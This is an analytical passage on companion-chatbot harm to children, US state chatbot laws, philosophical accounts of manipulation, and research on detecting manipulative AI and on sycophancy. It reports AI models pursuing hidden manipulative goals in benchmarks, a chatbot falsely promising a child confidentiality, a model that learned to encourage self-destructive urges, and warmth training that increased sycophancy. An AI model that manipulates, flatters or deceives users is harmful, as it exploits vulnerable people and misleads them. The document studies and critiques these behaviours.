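The most serious allegations concern children who died. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI character. His mother and other families sued the company. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company settled several suits this year accusing it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide.

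A lawsuit can bring out chat logs and company records that outsiders would not otherwise see. But a complaint presents one side's account, and a settlement ends the case without a court deciding what caused the death. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and painful for everyone. As with the logs of delusional spirals, the distress may also have come first and led the child to the chatbot. The chatbot could then have made things worse, made no difference or delayed the death, and it is very hard to tell which from one child's history.

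A test with invented children can show what the chatbot will write, but not what happens to a child. The lawsuits involve real children, but it is hard to show what the chatbot contributed to what happened to them.

Surveys indicate how many children could be affected. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a survey by the campaign group Common Sense Media, in which 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion and 52% did so at least a few times a month. In research by RAND, a policy institute, 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Neither figure measures grooming. A teenager who only jokes with a fictional character a few times a month counts as a regular user, and many of those who asked for help may have received sensible advice.

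Researchers can't ethically assign children to a chatbot that might groom them, but they could compare 17-year-old users with 18-year-olds before and after Character.AI withdrew open-ended chat from under-18s in November 2025. If the chats had been harming many of the 17-year-olds, their wellbeing should have improved relative to that of the 18-year-olds. The comparison would be imperfect, because some 17-year-olds will have lied about their age or moved to another app, and others may have been upset at losing a companion.

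### Character.AI shuts children out and goes bankrupt

Character.AI announced the change at the end of October 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company first limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, then gradually reduced the limit before banning them from open-ended chat on 25 November. It also introduced age checks. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, confirms that the ban applied from that date.

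The company removed children's conversations with its characters altogether instead of trying to make the characters less flattering or secretive. This avoids having to decide which traits are dangerous, but it also ends whatever good the conversations did. The ban depends on knowing who is a child. At the time of ParentsTogether Action's test a few months earlier, the company didn't verify ages, and children could use adult accounts.

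According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It put its platform up for sale, including the records of past conversations. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, of which 2.1 million belonged to registered minors. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, partly because the proposed terms didn't restrict how a buyer could use or resell the chats.

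In an earlier filing, attorneys general had described a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posed as a therapist. Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the chatbot promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A promise of confidentiality makes a frightened child more likely to talk. This promise was false because the company stored the chats, and a child could rely on it whether or not anyone intended to deceive.

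On 2 December, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform. The firm, incorporated less than three weeks earlier, offered more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It plans to keep the app running and will receive users' chat histories, but not the accounts or data of under-18s. The court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026.

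The exclusion addresses part of the attorneys general's complaint, but children who registered as adults will presumably look like adults to the buyer. It is also unclear what happens to the chats of someone who was 16 in 2023 and is an adult now. The attorneys general had specifically objected to selling chats that users wrote as minors.

### Which traits do the laws restrict?

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from companion chatbots and test them for harm to children. The orders only asked for information, and the restrictions on chatbot conversations have come from the states.

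The California Legislature acted first with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which defines a companion chatbot partly by its "adaptive, human-like responses" and its ability to sustain a relationship. Responsiveness therefore helps determine which products the law covers, but the law does not limit it. When operators know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or directly telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct. All operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and people injured by a violation can sue.

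A character could comply with all of this while telling a 13-year-old that she is the only person who understands it. The scope of the law is also uncertain in some cases. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that it isn't obvious when repeated conversations with a general-purpose chatbot become a sustained relationship.

California added to these rules in September 2026 with a law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who had used ChatGPT and died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes time limits for minors, mandatory safety plans, and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that developers must also publish yearly assessments of the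 risks to children and submit to independent audits. These measures limit exposure and make companies look for problems, but companies still mostly decide how their chatbots talk to users.

New York went much further with a law that bans about a dozen companion chatbot features for anyone under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the banned features include flattery, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. Yanes also lists unprompted emotional questions, and Xinhua lists building emotional dependency. Companies must check ages, and the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of models trained on unlawfully collected data.

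The two states' approaches look quite different when set against the parts of grooming.

| Part of grooming | California's 2025 law | New York's 2026 law, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Building trust | Minors must be told that the chatbot is an AI | Bans flattery, claimed feelings, claimed relationships and unprompted emotional questions |
| Isolation | No restriction | Bans encouraging secrecy |
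| Testing compliance | No restriction | No specific ban |
| Sexual content | Limits explicit images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct | Bans sexually explicit conversation |

The Washington and Oregon laws, with their limits on guilt-inducing farewells, fall somewhere between the two.

New York's list comes closest to what offenders do, because it covers the friendly part of grooming as well as the sexual part. For the same reason, it may also cover good conversations. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, says several of its categories are broad or undefined, which raises the question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Telling a child that her essay has a strong opening could be flattery or teaching, depending on the essay. A ban on encouraging secrecy blocks fewer harmless conversations, since a chatbot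 rarely has a good reason to ask a child to hide a conversation from her parents. There may be a good reason if the child's father is violent.

The ban on unprompted emotional questions is the hardest to judge. Suppose a fifteen-year-old asking for help with algebra mentions that her father died in March. A kind adult would ask how she was coping, but so would a groomer. A cautious company running a companion app in New York might have its chatbot go straight back to the algebra.

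## How can rapport be told apart from manipulation?

A kind adult and a groomer might ask a fifteen-year-old the same question, so we can't tell them apart by its wording. We would have to look at something else, such as what the speaker wants, what they conceal, or how the question affects the child. Philosophers disagree about which of these makes influence manipulative, and this matters for anyone writing a rule for chatbots or a program to enforce it.

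Suppose the widow from the workshop hears the same reply four times in a week: "It sounds as though part of you wants to, and part of you isn't ready." A counsellor says it after she tells him that she has been drinking more since March, wants to cut down and dreads the evenings. The counsellor practises motivational interviewing, a method of drawing out a client's own reasons for changing instead of supplying them. A fundraiser from the hospice that nursed her husband says it when asking her for £20 a month. Her companion app gives the same reply near midnight, when she tells it that she ought to go to bed. A scammer she met online says it when he wants her to move her savings to a trading site.

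Counsellors call this a reflection, because the speaker restates what the other person has said or implied. It helps people feel heard and keeps them talking. Most of us would say the scammer is manipulating her and the counsellor isn't, but would hesitate over the other two.

### Getting round someone's reason

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) begins with ten tactics that a man called Irving might use on a woman called Tonya once his arguments have failed. They include guilt, nagging and making her doubt her own judgement. The first is charm, which makes Tonya want to please him, so building rapport may itself be a form of manipulation.

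Hardly anything counts as manipulation if we take literally the common claim that manipulation bypasses reason. A subliminal message that makes someone buy a drink would count, if such messages work. None of Irving's tactics would, and neither would the scammer's. The four replies wouldn't either, because the widow hears the sentence and can think about it.

They may mean, more loosely, that manipulation brings something other than reasons into a decision, but that definition covers too much. A graphic picture of what smoking does may tell a smoker nothing new, and a smart suit at an interview is poor evidence of how the applicant is on other days, yet neither seems manipulative. The definition would also cover the counsellor's gentle voice. One could reply that an appeal to feeling is sometimes rational. Noggle points out that we would then have to say which appeals to feeling are manipulative,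 which is close to the question we started with.

Massimo Renzo also links manipulation to reason, but he argues that manipulators use a person's reasoning to undermine her efforts to respond to the reasons she has. This fits the scammer, who gives the widow plenty to reason about, including a screen showing her profits. It is harder to apply to the companion app, because staying up to talk may harm her health but help with her grief. We need to know which of her reasons matter before we can say that the app has interfered with them.

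### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology "to covertly influence another person's decision-making" by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert in this sense if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

The scammer clearly meets this definition, and the fundraiser doesn't, because everybody knows what a fundraiser wants. The counsellor is harder to classify, because people trained in motivational interviewing tend to reflect a client's reasons for changing more readily than her reasons for carrying on, and the client may not notice. But the client could ask about this, and a good counsellor would tell her. Whether the app's influence is hidden depends on how easily a user could find out why it answers goodbyes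 as it does.

In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation is often open. He borrows the case of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear", and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another example, a marketing expert approaching thirty sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works, but begins to wonder whether she should have children after all.

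Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target sees through it. Whether a car salesman manipulates a customer by playing on his pride would then depend on how alert the customer is, not on what the salesman does. It would also follow that victims could have prevented the manipulation by being more alert, and governments might prefer educating the public to restraining manipulators. Defining manipulation as influence that someone tries to hide would avoid this objection, but it would leave out Janice's father, who isn't trying to hide anything.

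Other philosophers think that only the manipulator's aim has to be hidden. Noggle's counterexample is a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. Companion apps provide a similar example when a character begs a user not to leave. The plea and its purpose are both obvious, but people in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments still stayed longer.

### Trickery and pressure

In 1996 Noggle proposed that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and guilt falls short if the person has done nothing wrong. Attention falls short if it is on something that hardly matters to the decision. On this view, manipulation is a broader kind of trickery than lying because it can target more than beliefs.

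A reflection is a claim about the listener, so it can be false. The counsellor's is accurate, because the widow has said both that she wants to drink less and that she dreads the evenings. But she told the app only that she ought to go to bed. If she was just tired, the app attributed a reluctance to her that she didn't feel, and she may now look for it and find it. An observer could check each reflection against the transcript. The scammer's would pass, however, because she really is torn about the savings. He deceives her with everything around the reflection, such as his name, his affection and the site.

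Noggle accepts that charm, nagging and emotional blackmail needn't involve trickery. Some philosophers explain such cases as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that a patient's refusal of a drug would be upsetting. The patient isn't convinced, but takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor.

This example shows that rapport can put people under pressure that nobody meant to apply. The patient gives way for the sake of the relationship, and would have cared little about a stranger's disappointment. Similarly, the warmth that makes it easy for the widow to confide in her counsellor could make it hard for her to admit that she drank on Sunday.

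In 1978 Joel Rudinow more or less defined manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This covers most cases but doesn't explain why two such different things share a name. In 2025 Noggle suggested that both work by inducing a mistake. Someone who has been tricked has a faulty belief or feeling, and someone who gives in to pressure acts against their better judgement.

Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, thinks no definition will succeed. He treats manipulation as a matter of degree that depends on features such as exploiting weaknesses, lack of openness and unwanted effects, none of which is essential. He counts calming someone's insecurities to ease a conversation as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. That would make much ordinary rapport manipulative but harmless. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* argues that definitions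 made up of a "laundry list" of features are hard to turn into designs or policies, and this criticism seems to apply to Cohen's approach too.

### Careless influence

Klenk's own proposal is that someone acts manipulatively if and only if both of these are true:

1. They aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. They disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

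The second condition concerns whether the method shows the person her reasons, not whether she has any. The fundraiser is acting manipulatively if she uses the reflection only because it raises money, and would have used it even if it told the widow nothing about why to give. This is true even if the hospice deserves £20 a month and the widow is glad to give it. The fundraiser is not acting manipulatively if she chooses the reflection to help the widow work out whether she wants to give.

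The same question applies to the counsellor. Drinking less would be good for his clients, but if he would switch to frightening them as soon as that proved more effective, he doesn't care whether his method shows them their reasons to drink less. Klenk doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition, and suspects that parents often manipulate young children permissibly. In a similar example from Noggle, a friend manipulates a woman into staying away from an abusive partner. The friend may be justified, although it would have been better to find another way.

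| Account | Counsellor | Fundraiser | Companion app | Scammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No, if he would explain his method | No | Only if she couldn't easily learn why it says this | Yes |
| Trickery | No | No, unless she exaggerates the need | Yes, if the widow wasn't reluctant | Yes, through the surrounding lies |
| Pressure | Perhaps, if she fears disappointing him | Perhaps, if refusing is awkward | Yes, if a plea follows | Yes, once he presses for money |
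| Carelessness about revealing reasons | No, if he wants her to see her own reasons | Yes, if any line that raised money would do | Yes for the company, if it chose the line to keep her talking | Yes |

Every account except the literal version of bypassing reason counts the scammer as a manipulator. Nearly all the other verdicts depend on what the speaker would do if asked, what the widow felt, why someone chose the sentence, or what comes next, rather than on the sentence itself.

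### A speaker with no clear intent

The app is the hardest case because it may have no intentions. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's theory as defining manipulative acts by what an agent intentionally does to another person's attitudes. If training has only made certain farewells more likely, the app may not be trying to keep the widow up. In that case, under such a theory, nobody has manipulated her unless someone at the company meant to.

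We could look for the intention at the company. If its staff compared several farewells and kept the one after which users stayed longest, they aimed at an effect and were careless in Klenk's sense, because they ignored whether the farewell gave anyone a reason to stay. But if the staff never thought about farewells, and the model picked up the line from romantic fiction, it is less clear that anybody had the aim Klenk's first condition requires.

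Whether the trickery account requires an intention depends on an old dispute. Some philosophers say that manipulators try to induce a belief or feeling they themselves regard as faulty, while others say it need only be faulty in fact. The two usually coincide in people, but the factual version is much easier to apply to a model, because we can ask whether the widow was really reluctant to go to bed without asking what the model believed about her.

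In 2023, Micah Carroll and three colleagues wrote an account of manipulation specifically for AI. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its criteria as incentives, intent, covertness and harmfulness. Applying them means asking whether training rewarded the system for changing people, whether it acts as if it were pursuing that reward, whether people can tell, and whether it hurts them. The intent criterion concerns how the system behaves, so researchers can look for intent without settling whether a model really wants anything.

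Williams and colleagues' simulation shows what such behaviour could look like. Their model learned to encourage self-destructive urges in the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so, and gave everyone else sound advice. A random flaw wouldn't have affected only those users. The app would look similarly purposeful if it suggested reluctance mainly to people who could be talked into staying, and less so if it said the same thing to everyone.

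Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet higher standards on deception and manipulation than we usually apply to people. One reason to agree is that a shop assistant's flattery reaches a few dozen customers a day, while a popular model's reaches millions. But we would still need to decide whether a higher standard applies to the model's aims, its methods or its effects.

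### How companies and the law draw the line

In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers led by Seliem El-Sayed defined manipulation by its method. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports that El-Sayed's team divides AI persuasion into rational persuasion, which relies on good arguments, and manipulation, which distorts the facts and plays on people's biases and mental shortcuts. The team also lists trust and rapport among the mechanisms through which an AI can manipulate people.

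Listing rapport as a mechanism doesn't make every use of it manipulative. Nobody could do the counsellor's job without it. The list is more useful for showing developers where to look for trouble than for testing single replies, because every warm reply would fail such a test.

Developers' rules for their models put more weight on aims and openness. In 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI told the models not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users. That rule applies to a model that has picked up a goal in training, but not to one following a scammer's instructions, because the agenda is then the scammer's. Other rules have to cover that case.

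Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, permits appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. It also treats Claude's discomfort with disclosing how it is influencing someone as a warning sign. This disclosure test works well on the four speakers. The counsellor could say, "I'm repeating your reasons because it helps people decide," and the fundraiser could say much the same. The scammer couldn't disclose his method without losing the money. An app couldn't comfortably tell the widow that it had mentioned her reluctance because people who hear this stay longer.

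The test still has two gaps. Janice's father would pass it because he has disclosed everything. Also, a model can disclose its reason for a reply only if it can identify that reason. If training on users' approval has shaped its manner, it may mislabel a flattering reply as support without lying.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is narrower. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" only if these have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

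A scam run by a chatbot would meet these conditions. A farewell that keeps someone talking for another minute and a half almost certainly wouldn't, because the harm is too small, although thousands of such minutes might add up to serious harm. Under the words "or effect", a company can apparently break the rule without meaning to distort anyone's decision, but "purposefully" seems to require that it at least meant to use the technique. It is unclear how that would apply to a technique that emerged in training. The newer rules for minors avoid some of this difficulty by naming particular behaviours.

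### What a judge finds when it can read the model's mind

Even if we settle on a definition, we still need to know whether an observer can apply it to a conversation. Yue and colleagues built CogManip, a benchmark (a standard set of tests), to measure manipulation in 1,000 invented situations, from emotional support to shopping and political controversies. Thirteen models each played the assistant in every situation, in four-turn conversations with GPT-4o as the user. The assistant had a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. Before each reply, it wrote out reasoning that the user couldn't see.

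A version of GPT-4o then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies. Four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2, had average total scores above 30 out of 150. One of the most common strategies was winning trust through excessive empathy, flattery or compliance.

The judge could read the private reasoning as well as the replies. Yue and colleagues told it that covert manipulation might consist of "one extra empathetic sentence", and that it must give such a sentence points if the model had planned it as a strategy. In effect, they treated rapport as manipulation when it served a hidden plan. That definition is reasonable, but few people could apply it outside a laboratory, because a scam victim, for example, can't read the scammer's plan.

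Even when it could see the plans, the AI judge agreed only moderately with people. Fourteen trained annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations, with two people scoring each one. After Yue and colleagues adjusted for how harshly each annotator scored, the correlation between human and AI scores was 0.459, which means the AI's scores account for about a fifth (0.459 squared) of the variation in the human ones. Yue and colleagues take this as support for the judge. The agreement is better than chance, but too weak to justify accusing a particular model of manipulating a particular user.

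Another result suggests that the judge may mistake restraint for manipulation. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect users' autonomy, its scores fell for fostering dependence and emotional blackmail but rose for several other strategies, including posing as neutral while favoring a conclusion. Yue and colleagues think these increases may reflect caution rather than clearly harmful manipulation. Neutral text can look the same whether an adviser is honestly holding back an opinion or hiding it to manipulate the user.

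The benchmark also scored how well the simulated user resisted, and this score fell as manipulation scores rose (a correlation of −0.89). This is weak evidence about real people because the same judge gave both scores, and GPT-4o, playing the user, was told to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant touched on the user's weaknesses.

### Warnings that come from the manipulator's own plan

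In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested whether pointing out manipulation helps real people resist it. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as nudging people towards risky financial decisions. For about half the participants, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then tagged replies that used a manipulative tactic, and people could click to see the suspicious phrase, the name of the tactic and the aim it might serve.

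People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 in the chatbot's direction without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, a banner warning of sycophancy had no detectable effect on people's judgement, so it may help to point to particular phrases and explain their purpose. But people may also react more strongly to an accusation of manipulation than to one of flattery. Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags and explanations together. They didn't test an honest chatbot, so we can't tell how much people would have resisted good advice with the same tags.

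In DISARM, the chatbot chose a tactic and an aim before each reply, and the interface displayed both, so nothing was detected. Smith and colleagues did this to test the effect of warnings separately from the accuracy of a detector, but a real manipulator won't disclose its plan.

They had also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers and a language model each labelled the same 100 replies. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The researchers' kappas with each other ranged from 0.352 to 0.486. The language model's kappas with them ranged from 0.010 to 0.106, barely better than chance. Since even the people agreed only moderately, part of the problem must be that a reply's purpose can't be determined from its text alone.

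The participants seldom questioned the chatbot's motives, even after the warning. They did so in fewer than 5% of their messages, and disputed what it said about six times as often. One participant asked, "are you trying to manipulate me". The question is sensible, but a manipulator can answer no, as the scammer would.

### A second model that reads along

Wachowiak and colleagues got better results from the text alone. They gave people a "warden", a second language model that reads the conversation as it happens and privately advises the user. The warden has no access to the first model's reasoning and can't block its messages. In their experiment, 120 people made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files a coding program could open, which business strategy to present and which fund to invest in. The AI was honest in two of the four, chosen at random, and in the others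 had a hidden goal, such as selling a poor fund with a high broker's fee.

| | Without a warden | With a warden |
|---|---|---|
| People chose what the manipulative AI wanted | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| Simulated users chose what the manipulative AI wanted | 34.7% | 12.3% |

The warden also made people less likely to follow honest advice, lowering honest AIs' success rate by 8.6 percentage points with real people and 14.8 points with simulated ones. In the hiring task, it too often mistook a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. Its 19-point benefit against manipulators in that task wasn't statistically significant. In the investment task, it sometimes treated an honest adviser's interest in the best average return as suspect.

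It isn't clear why the warden helped when Smith and colleagues' classifier failed, but its task was probably easier. It only had to notice that a conversation was pushing towards a choice, not name the tactic in each reply. An observer could also compare facts about the options, such as the candidates' records or the funds' fees, so an AI that kept praising the worse one would look odd. An observer has no such facts to compare when someone tells the widow that part of her isn't ready for bed.

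Some of the protection may come from general suspicion. In the simulations, an instruction to be sceptical and watch for manipulation worked about as well as some of the wardens, though the best wardens did better. Other simulations suggest that the content of the advice also matters. Participants trusted the warden fairly well (3.9 out of 5), which is harmful when its advice is wrong.

False alarms would matter more outside the laboratory, where presumably far fewer than half of conversations are manipulative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, and that a warden catches 90% of those but also wrongly warns people in 5% of honest conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be right. Any detector for a rare offence has the same problem. Users would soon learn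 to ignore the warnings, or would come to distrust honest chatbots as well as manipulative ones.

### Where the evidence is

If a hidden aim doesn't change the wording of a message, reading the message more carefully won't reveal the aim. For example, a widow might be writing to someone who is either a friend or a scammer. By Bayes' rule, each message she receives multiplies the odds that the sender is a scammer by the probability that a scammer would send it, divided by the probability that a friend would. If both are equally likely to send it, the odds don't change.

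Suppose a bank employee puts the odds that a man sending messages is a scammer at 1 to 99. If the man sends only what a kind friend would send, and with the same probability, the likelihood ratio for each message is 1, so after 200 messages the odds are still 1 to 99. This would explain why ordinary safety filters let a week of romance-baiting through. A cleverer filter would have done no better on messages that really were the same as a friend's.

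Suppose he suggests on three separate occasions that she not mention something to her son, and that each suggestion is three times as likely from a scammer as from a friend. If the occasions are independent, the odds rise 27-fold, to about a 21% chance that he is a scammer. None of the three would justify a phone call by itself. If he then asks her to put her savings into an unknown trading site, and a scammer is 100 times as likely as a friend to ask this, the chance rises to about 96%. Again, these numbers are only illustrative.

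The final request is therefore often the best evidence, and it comes before the widow sends any money. A bank can act on it without deciding whether six weeks of affection were sincere. But this works only when the manipulator has to ask for something recognizable. A companion app designed to take up her time can do so minute by minute, without ever making a request that a bank or a son would notice, and a chatbot designed to change her vote may not ask for anything.

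Observers can also look for the purpose outside the conversation. A company's staff can read the instructions a business has given its chatbot, and a regulator can demand records of how an app's farewells were chosen. Neither method works when a criminal runs an open model on his own computer. If nobody told a model to manipulate or planned its manner, the evidence may appear only across many users. De Freitas and colleagues showed a pattern by collecting 200 conversations from each app and comparing them with an app that let people leave. A single goodbye that pressed the user to stay wouldn't have shown much, because it might have suited the character.

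## Can a model be warm without being sycophantic?

An observer often can't tell rapport from manipulation, so a developer might instead try to change the model so that it stays kind but stops telling people what they want to hear. People can do this, as the nurse with the drinking patient shows. Suppose the widow writes: "I've hardly slept since March. I think it's safe to take two of my tablets instead of one." A warm, honest reply would acknowledge how exhausting that must be and ask her to check with a pharmacist before changing the dose. A sycophantic reply would tell her that she knows her own body best. Both replies sound kind, so a model that learns to be kind may learn to give the sycophantic one.

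### Training models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, from an eight-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, making each reply warmer without changing its meaning or facts. The warmer replies had more empathy, informal language and validation, and more words like "we". The researchers then trained the five models to write this way.

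The warm models made more mistakes on questions with checkable answers. On average, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. These averages are all below the rise of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary for general readers, uses the example of the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

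The researchers also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several analyses, so small differences between them mean little. But sadness clearly widened the gap, while anger, happiness and closeness did not. The widow's message about her tablets contains both sadness and a false belief, so it is the kind of message a warm model handles worst.

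After warmth training, the models scored about as well as before on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

In the most important check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the five models to be cold, using the same conversations with replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes. However, the cold replies may have differed in more than warmth, since training a model to be direct also trains it to state answers plainly.

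### Is warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, think the retraining causes most of the decline in factuality and reliability. A model trained on a narrow set of conversations can get worse at other tasks, whatever the tone of those conversations. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained three models on it, once with the original replies and once with warm ones.

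The models trained on the original replies also got worse. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 39% to 25% after training on the original replies, but rose to 41% after training on the warm ones. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 82% to 55% with the original replies and to 59% with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues also used versions of the four tests on which Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models had made more mistakes. In twelve comparisons across the three models, the warm version did better than the neutral one in seven, worse in four, and the same in one.

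This is a serious objection, but it doesn't invalidate the result from the cold models. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, and at least two of their models were small. Heavy retraining may damage a small model so much that any effect of warmth is hard to see. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on larger models, which the retraining itself seems to have harmed little. The original replies also came from ChatGPT, so they were probably fairly warm already.

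Shi and colleagues' test couldn't have shown much of an increase in sycophancy either, because Llama resisted the user's view in only 3.7% of cases before any retraining.

They then trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, replies were direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support, and firm when a user invited flattery. Most of the earlier losses disappeared in both versions, which supports their point about retraining. But uniform warmth still hurt performance on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

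| Model | Honesty score before training | All replies warm | Tone suited to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The results in the last column reflect more than tone, because the firm examples also taught the models to stand by an answer. Still, they suggest that the drawbacks of warmth depend on what else a model learns with it.

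Ibrahim and colleagues offer a similar explanation. People who sound warm in writing also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model that learned from such text may have linked the two. Raters who prefer agreeable replies could have strengthened the link during preference training. If so, the problem comes from the training data rather than from warmth itself, and a developer could weaken the link with examples of people who are kind while disagreeing. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using the replies of skilled therapists, but leave open whether this would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

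### When a test mistakes kindness for flattery

Some of the apparent link between warmth and sycophancy may come from how researchers measure sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) borrow the concept of conversational receptiveness from social psychology. A receptive speaker shows that they understand the other person's view and are willing to consider it, even if they then reject it. For example, someone can say they see why you like a poem and then tell you it has serious flaws.

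Isley and colleagues collected comments from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing ones that told the poster they had. They had a language model rewrite these comments to be more receptive without changing the verdict, and the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. The rewritten comments scored much higher on common measures of social sycophancy, which count features such as validation, positivity and indirect wording. A developer who trained a model to score low on these measures could end up with one that is merely blunt.

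People preferred the receptive versions. In an experiment with 200 participants, rewriting raised quality ratings of human comments by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. It raised ratings of models' replies by only 0.13 points, perhaps because they were already fairly receptive. The overall preference held even among participants who thought the writer was in the wrong. But the participants were judging advice to someone else, and people may like gentle criticism less when they receive it themselves.

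Other researchers build the confusion between warmth and sycophancy into their training examples. For example, to get less sycophantic replies for comparison, *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) used a prompt asking for ones that were more dismissive, less helpful and more critical of the user. The difference found inside a model between two such sets of replies will mix rudeness with independence.

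Ordinary users may also have difficulty telling warmth from sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people consistently linked sycophancy with empathy, so asking users whether a model is empathetic won't show whether it is honest.

### Separate directions for agreement and praise

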